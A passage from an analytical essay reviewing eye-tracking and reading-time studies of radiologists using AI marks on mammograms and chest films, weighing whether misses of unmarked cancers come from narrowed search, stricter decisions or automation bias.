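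They might also be making less effort because they had help. Gaze recordings could distinguish the two explanations, since a narrower search would shift time from the ribs to the lungs, while less effort should reduce the time spent on both. The set would also need films without fractures, so that researchers could count false reports of fractures. Fractures should be rare and mixed with other abnormalities, or the radiologists would soon learn to look for them.

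Even then, radiologists would know that other abnormalities might appear, so the experiment would measure divided attention. A strict test of inattentional blindness would resemble the breast mass study, with one unexpected abnormality on the last scan and the software on for half the radiologists. Each radiologist would provide only one yes-or-no result, so researchers would need about 93 radiologists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 30% to 50%. The total would be nearly four times the number of radiologists who marked nodules for Williams and colleagues.

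## Where readers look when current AI marks the image

Researchers have recently tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with commercial AI and chest films with simulated AI marks. Some of the images contained a cancer or nodule with no mark on it, so the recordings provide some evidence on whether marks end or narrow the search and whether radiologists miss what the software leaves unmarked. The researchers didn't test a marked nodule alongside an unmarked fracture.

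### More time on the lesion, less of the breast

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, both with and without an AI program. Half the women had breast cancer. The program gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100 and puts the whole examination in a risk category.

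| Measure (average) | Without AI | With AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | .33 |
| Share of breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | .006 |
| Time before the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | .13 |

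Coverage, the share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, fell by about a seventh with AI. Even without AI, the radiologists left almost nine-tenths of the breast outside that range, which fits experts' patchy coverage of chest films.

Gommers and colleagues concluded that the radiologists searched more efficiently, spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. But coverage measures the area they looked at, so it can't show how long they looked. Reading time rose by 1.4 seconds and time on the lesion by 1.0 second, so there is no sign that they spent less time away from the lesion, although this comparison is rough because the reading times include women without cancer. They may have spent about as long elsewhere but looked at fewer places, and some of that time may have gone to the program's scores and to marks on normal tissue.

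These results do not support the idea that AI marks make radiologists stop early. They look more like the results of the chest CT experiment in which readers spent less time on other slices when a nodule was present, but their total reading time hardly changed.

The radiologists switched on the region marks themselves, partway through each reading. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a news report on the study, says that their fixations covered more of the breast before they switched the marks on than afterwards. The marks may have narrowed the search, but coverage would have fallen anyway if the radiologists did most of their general searching first and then used the marks to check particular spots, as they probably did.

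### Efficient or too narrow

Looking at less of the breast is efficient if the skipped tissue is normal but harmful if it contains a cancer, and the gaze recordings would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing whether radiologists using the program found fewer of the cancers it left unmarked. The averages in the table don't show this because they pool all 75 cancers.

A large loss on a few cancers could easily disappear in those averages. Suppose the program left 5 of the 75 cancers unmarked, and radiologists' sensitivity for those 5 fell by 30 percentage points when they used it. Overall sensitivity would drop by only 2 points. A gain of 8 points on the other 70 cancers would still produce the 5.5-point rise in the table.

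The program probably missed few of these cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial in which Wolfe points out that the program alone did better than the radiologists using it. He writes that it could have flagged every woman with cancer, but would also have flagged half the women without it. With a program this accurate on the test images, researchers have little chance to see what happens when it is wrong.

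The types of error offer some evidence that AI marks did not harmfully narrow radiologists' search. If radiologists had missed cancers because they looked at less of the breast, search errors should have made up a larger share of their misses with AI. *Sharper screening* reports no significant difference in search, recognition or decision errors. The sensitivities imply that radiologists missed cancers in 165 readings without AI and 115 with it, but many of these misses must involve the same few difficult cancers, so a modest change in the mix of errors could have gone undetected.

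The program can also show a low risk score, which can reassure radiologists more directly than unmarked tissue because they don't have to guess what a lack of marks means. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that a low score probably helped radiologists move quickly through normal cases, while a high score led them to look again. If a cancer is present, a low score could do more harm than a lack of marks.

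Gommers considers the risk from wrong AI information relatively low because the programs perform about as well as radiologists. That argument concerns how often the AI is wrong, but doesn't show how many cancers radiologists miss when it is.

Half the women in the study had cancer, which may also have kept the radiologists alert. The Dutch screening programme found cancer in 0.72% of the women it screened in 2024 (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says readers miss more as disease becomes rarer. Radiologists in ordinary screening might therefore accept a reassuring score more readily than those in the study did.

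### Cancers that current AI left unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial program that displayed every region scoring at least 10 out of 100. An eye tracker recorded where they looked in both rounds.

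The AI had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed another 14. Of the cases without cancer, it had falsely marked 14 and left 6 unmarked.

Median sensitivity for the 14 unmarked cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it (p < 0.01). The typical reader recalled 10 of the 14 women without AI but only 5 or 6 with it. Readers could evidently see something suspicious in most of these cases without AI, so the cancers weren't simply too faint to detect.

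The loss is larger than in the British study of 2004, where readers' recall rate for unmarked cancers was 25 percentage points lower among those who saw the old software's output. The comparison is also better here, because the same people read the cases with and without AI. But with only 14 cancers, a few unusual ones could affect the result considerably.

The readers always used AI in the second round, so practice could have contributed to the difference. If having seen the cases before had any effect, it should have made the cancers easier to find, so the order of the rounds is a less likely explanation for the drop in sensitivity. But readers may also have become stricter about recalling women in the second round, which would have lowered sensitivity.

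Some evidence suggests that readers did become stricter. On the 14 cancer-free cases with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning fewer false recalls. Under the bell-curve assumption, an equal shift in the decision threshold would have reduced sensitivity on the unmarked cancers from 71% to about 51%. Stricter decisions could therefore explain about 20 points of the 32-point fall in sensitivity, and a poorer ability to tell these cancers from normal tissue could explain the other 12. These figures are approximate because they come from medians and compare different kinds of case.

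A stricter threshold wouldn't rule out an effect of the AI, because the AI may have caused readers to adopt it. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without AI. The program placed three marks on the mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers then marked a suspicious area. The readers may have taken the low scores to mean that the spots were probably harmless. A low-scoring mark seems unlikely to satisfy a radiologist the way finding an abnormality would.

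The 32-point loss is a poor guide to how many cancers a screening programme would miss, because the researchers selected cases the AI got wrong. As a result, the AI missed 35% of the cancers in this set. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had used AI only to a limited extent. Readers with long experience of a more reliable program might trust it more, and so be more likely to overlook a cancer it misses, but they would see such cancers much less often.

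### Small changes in gaze

On the unmarked cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it (p = 0.03). Taib and colleagues also found shorter fixations with AI, but news reports disagree about where. AuntMinnie puts them in cases with unmarked cancers. The researchers' own abstract puts them in cancer-free cases with false marks, where the average fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Hall agrees with the abstract and quotes the researchers as calling this a "more superficial review" of false marks. (The 54 and 56 seconds in that article should be 0.54 and 0.56.)

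AuntMinnie therefore seems to have reported the result for the wrong cases. Shorter fixations on unmarked cancers would suggest that readers inspected those images less carefully, whereas shorter fixations on images with false marks may just mean that readers got better at dismissing the marks.

The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity on the same cancers fell by nearly half. The drop in fixation rate amounts to about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading, which could matter if that fixation would have landed on the cancer. But an average over the whole reading doesn't show where readers looked.

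A lower fixation rate doesn't establish that readers looked at fewer places, because the total number of fixations could stay the same if AI lengthened the reading. For example, a reader makes about 13 fixations in 28 seconds at 0.47 per second, and about 13 in 30 seconds at 0.44 per second.

The rates are oddly low, since people usually move their eyes about four times a second. The researchers must have counted only some of the fixations. AuntMinnie reports that the cameras recorded "maintained gaze over specific image areas", which may explain the low rates. If so, the figures leave out much of the search.

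Practice is a more serious problem for the gaze results than for sensitivity, because readers who had already seen an image might need fewer looks at it. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. A practice effect should also have changed gaze on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly. This is a fair argument against practice as the cause, but the lack of a significant change in one group doesn't prove that the groups differed.

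Taib and colleagues suggest that reduced search effort led readers to miss the unmarked cancers. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, goes further and says the search "contracted", which a fixation rate can't show. The gaze changes seem too small to explain most of the missed cancers. More likely, readers often looked at the suspicious tissue but decided against recall because the AI hadn't marked it. To check this, the researchers would need to compare how long readers looked at each cancer in the two rounds.

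### Marks elsewhere or no marks at all

As with the older software, separating a first-find effect from an all-clear effect requires comparing readers' sensitivity for unmarked cancers in cases with marks elsewhere and in cases with no marks. In their abstract, Taib and colleagues give one sensitivity figure for all 14 unmarked cancers and don't say how many of those cases had marks elsewhere. Some probably did, since the program displayed regions with scores as low as 10.

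Those figures don't show whether the 32-point drop occurred because readers missed other abnormalities after finding the first, or because they trusted that areas the AI left unmarked were normal. Distraction by false marks could also have contributed. The researchers could make the comparison using the readings they already have.

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest films, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew boxes on the films to imitate an AI program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists to expect that accuracy. They put a box on 96 of the lesions. Of the other 24 films with a lesion, 12 had no box and 12 had a box in the wrong place.

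The table shows how many of the unmarked lesions each radiologist found. The last two columns are recalculated from the radiologists' overall sensitivity and their results on the other films.

| Radiologist | No box on film: read without AI | No box on film: read with AI | Wrong box: read without AI | Wrong box: read with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 2 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
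| 3 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Total | 20 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

With the simulated AI, the three radiologists together found three fewer unmarked lesions on films with no box and six fewer on films with a box in the wrong place. A first-find effect added to an all-clear effect could produce this pattern. But the whole loss came from the second radiologist, and the other two found slightly more of the unmarked lesions when they had the simulated AI.

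The second radiologist seems to have relied heavily on the boxes. With the boxes displayed, this reader got 95 of the 96 correctly marked films right but also called 10 of the 12 falsely marked normal films abnormal. The reader's performance on unmarked lesions fell sharply whether or not a box appeared elsewhere on the film. This is better evidence of automation bias than of satisfaction of search, although one reader's results can't show how radiologists in general behave.

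Of the 180 films, 60 had no box, and 12 of those 60 (one in five) showed a lesion, so it was a mistake to assume that a film without a box was clear. The radiologists knew the AI's nominal sensitivity and could have expected it to miss some lesions. In clinical work, most films have no nodule, so a missing box would be a much more reliable sign that a film is clear.

The films with a wrong box may also exaggerate any first-find effect. No film showed more than one nodule or mass, and the radiologists may have noticed this. If they did, those who accepted a wrong box had a good reason to stop looking for another lesion. The researchers told them to assess only the lungs, so the experiment can't show whether a box on a nodule would make a rib fracture easier to miss.

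### Reading time and the number of marks

In the mammogram study by Taib's group, median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more (p = 0.001). If marks ended the search, radiologists should have finished sooner on the marked cases.

A similar pattern appears with older software in ordinary work. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,832 screening mammograms that ten radiologists had read at one hospital. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each, and 22% had none. Each additional mark increased reading time by 4.35%. At that rate, a mammogram that would take two minutes with no marks would take about 2 minutes 22 seconds with four. The researchers had suspected that radiologists ignored marks when there were many.

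These times make it unlikely that radiologists accept the first mark and immediately stop. But as in the timing experiments with an added nodule, total times don't show whether readers spent less time searching everything else. Suppose a reader takes 2 seconds to check each of four marks in a 34-second reading. That leaves 26 seconds for the rest of the examination, about the same as with no marks. If each check takes 4 seconds, only 18 seconds remain.

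Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure radiologists spent the extra time on the marks. They measured the time between one signed report and the next, which includes writing the report and any short interruptions. They used only weekend readings, when radiologists had fewer other duties, and excluded unusually long intervals.

Mammograms with many marks may also take longer to read because software tends to mark suspicious-looking tissue, which radiologists would spend time on anyway. Schwartz and colleagues partly accounted for this by adjusting for the number of images, breast density and the radiologist's final assessment. The 25- and 34-second figures in the newer study come from different cases, and the cases with four or more marks probably included many obvious cancers that the AI had marked on more than one view.

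The chest film experiment avoids this difficulty because the radiologists read the same films with and without boxes. On correctly marked films, they read for 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes but looked at the lesion for only 1.3 seconds longer. They spent the other 3.6 seconds or so looking elsewhere, and their gaze crossed 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. If the box had acted as a first find that ended the search, the time spent looking elsewhere and the share of the lungs viewed should both have fallen.

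The radiologists may have been checking the marked spot rather than searching for another lesion. Radiologists tend to compare a doubtful nodule with other parts of a chest film, and they have reason to do so when one box in five is wrong. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze path crossed, including places the eye passed over without stopping. Repeated comparisons would increase that measure even if the radiologist never looked for anything new. Gommers's group counted only fixations in its mammogram study, which may partly explain why the coverage figure fell there.

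The order of sessions may explain another part of the difference. The chest film readers always saw the boxes in the first session and read without them at least two weeks later. People often speed up with practice, so the session with boxes would probably have taken longer even if the boxes had no effect. In Taib's study, AI always came second, so practice would have made the search with AI look less thorough. Both studies found the change that practice would produce, so neither result should carry much weight until researchers repeat the experiments with half the readers starting in each condition.

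### Marks shown late or on request

A mark can act as a first find only if the radiologist sees it before finding the other lesion. In the chest film experiment, the boxes were on screen from the start, and radiologists first looked at the marked lesions 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without boxes. In the mammogram study where radiologists switched on the marks themselves, they did not look at the lesion any sooner with AI. They usually first looked at it within about four seconds, probably often before they had turned on the marks.

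The study by Gommers's group is therefore a weak test of whether a mark acts as a first find. In many cases, the radiologist had probably already seen the cancer, and the mark only confirmed it. The result might have been different if the marks had been visible from the first fixation. RSNA reports that the group later compared AI information shown immediately with information shown on request, and Gommers's 2026 thesis has a chapter on automation bias and the timing of AI support.

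AI feedback can change a correct decision even when readers see it only after interpreting the image. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs, then saw the AI feedback and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 points.

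The participants had already searched each image and reached a diagnosis before they saw the feedback, so a shorter initial search can't explain those losses. They must have changed their minds afterward, which supports the idea that radiologists sometimes dismiss an unmarked cancer they have already seen.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed the assessment category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted it more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. People cannot always explain their own decisions well, but the answers suggest that AI can reassure a reader without making them look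 at the image again.

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI output. This should work well for a rib fracture that a nodule program leaves unmarked, but less well for a second nodule that the program should have marked and didn't. The radiologist may record that nodule on the first reading, then see that it has no mark and decide it was only a blood vessel.
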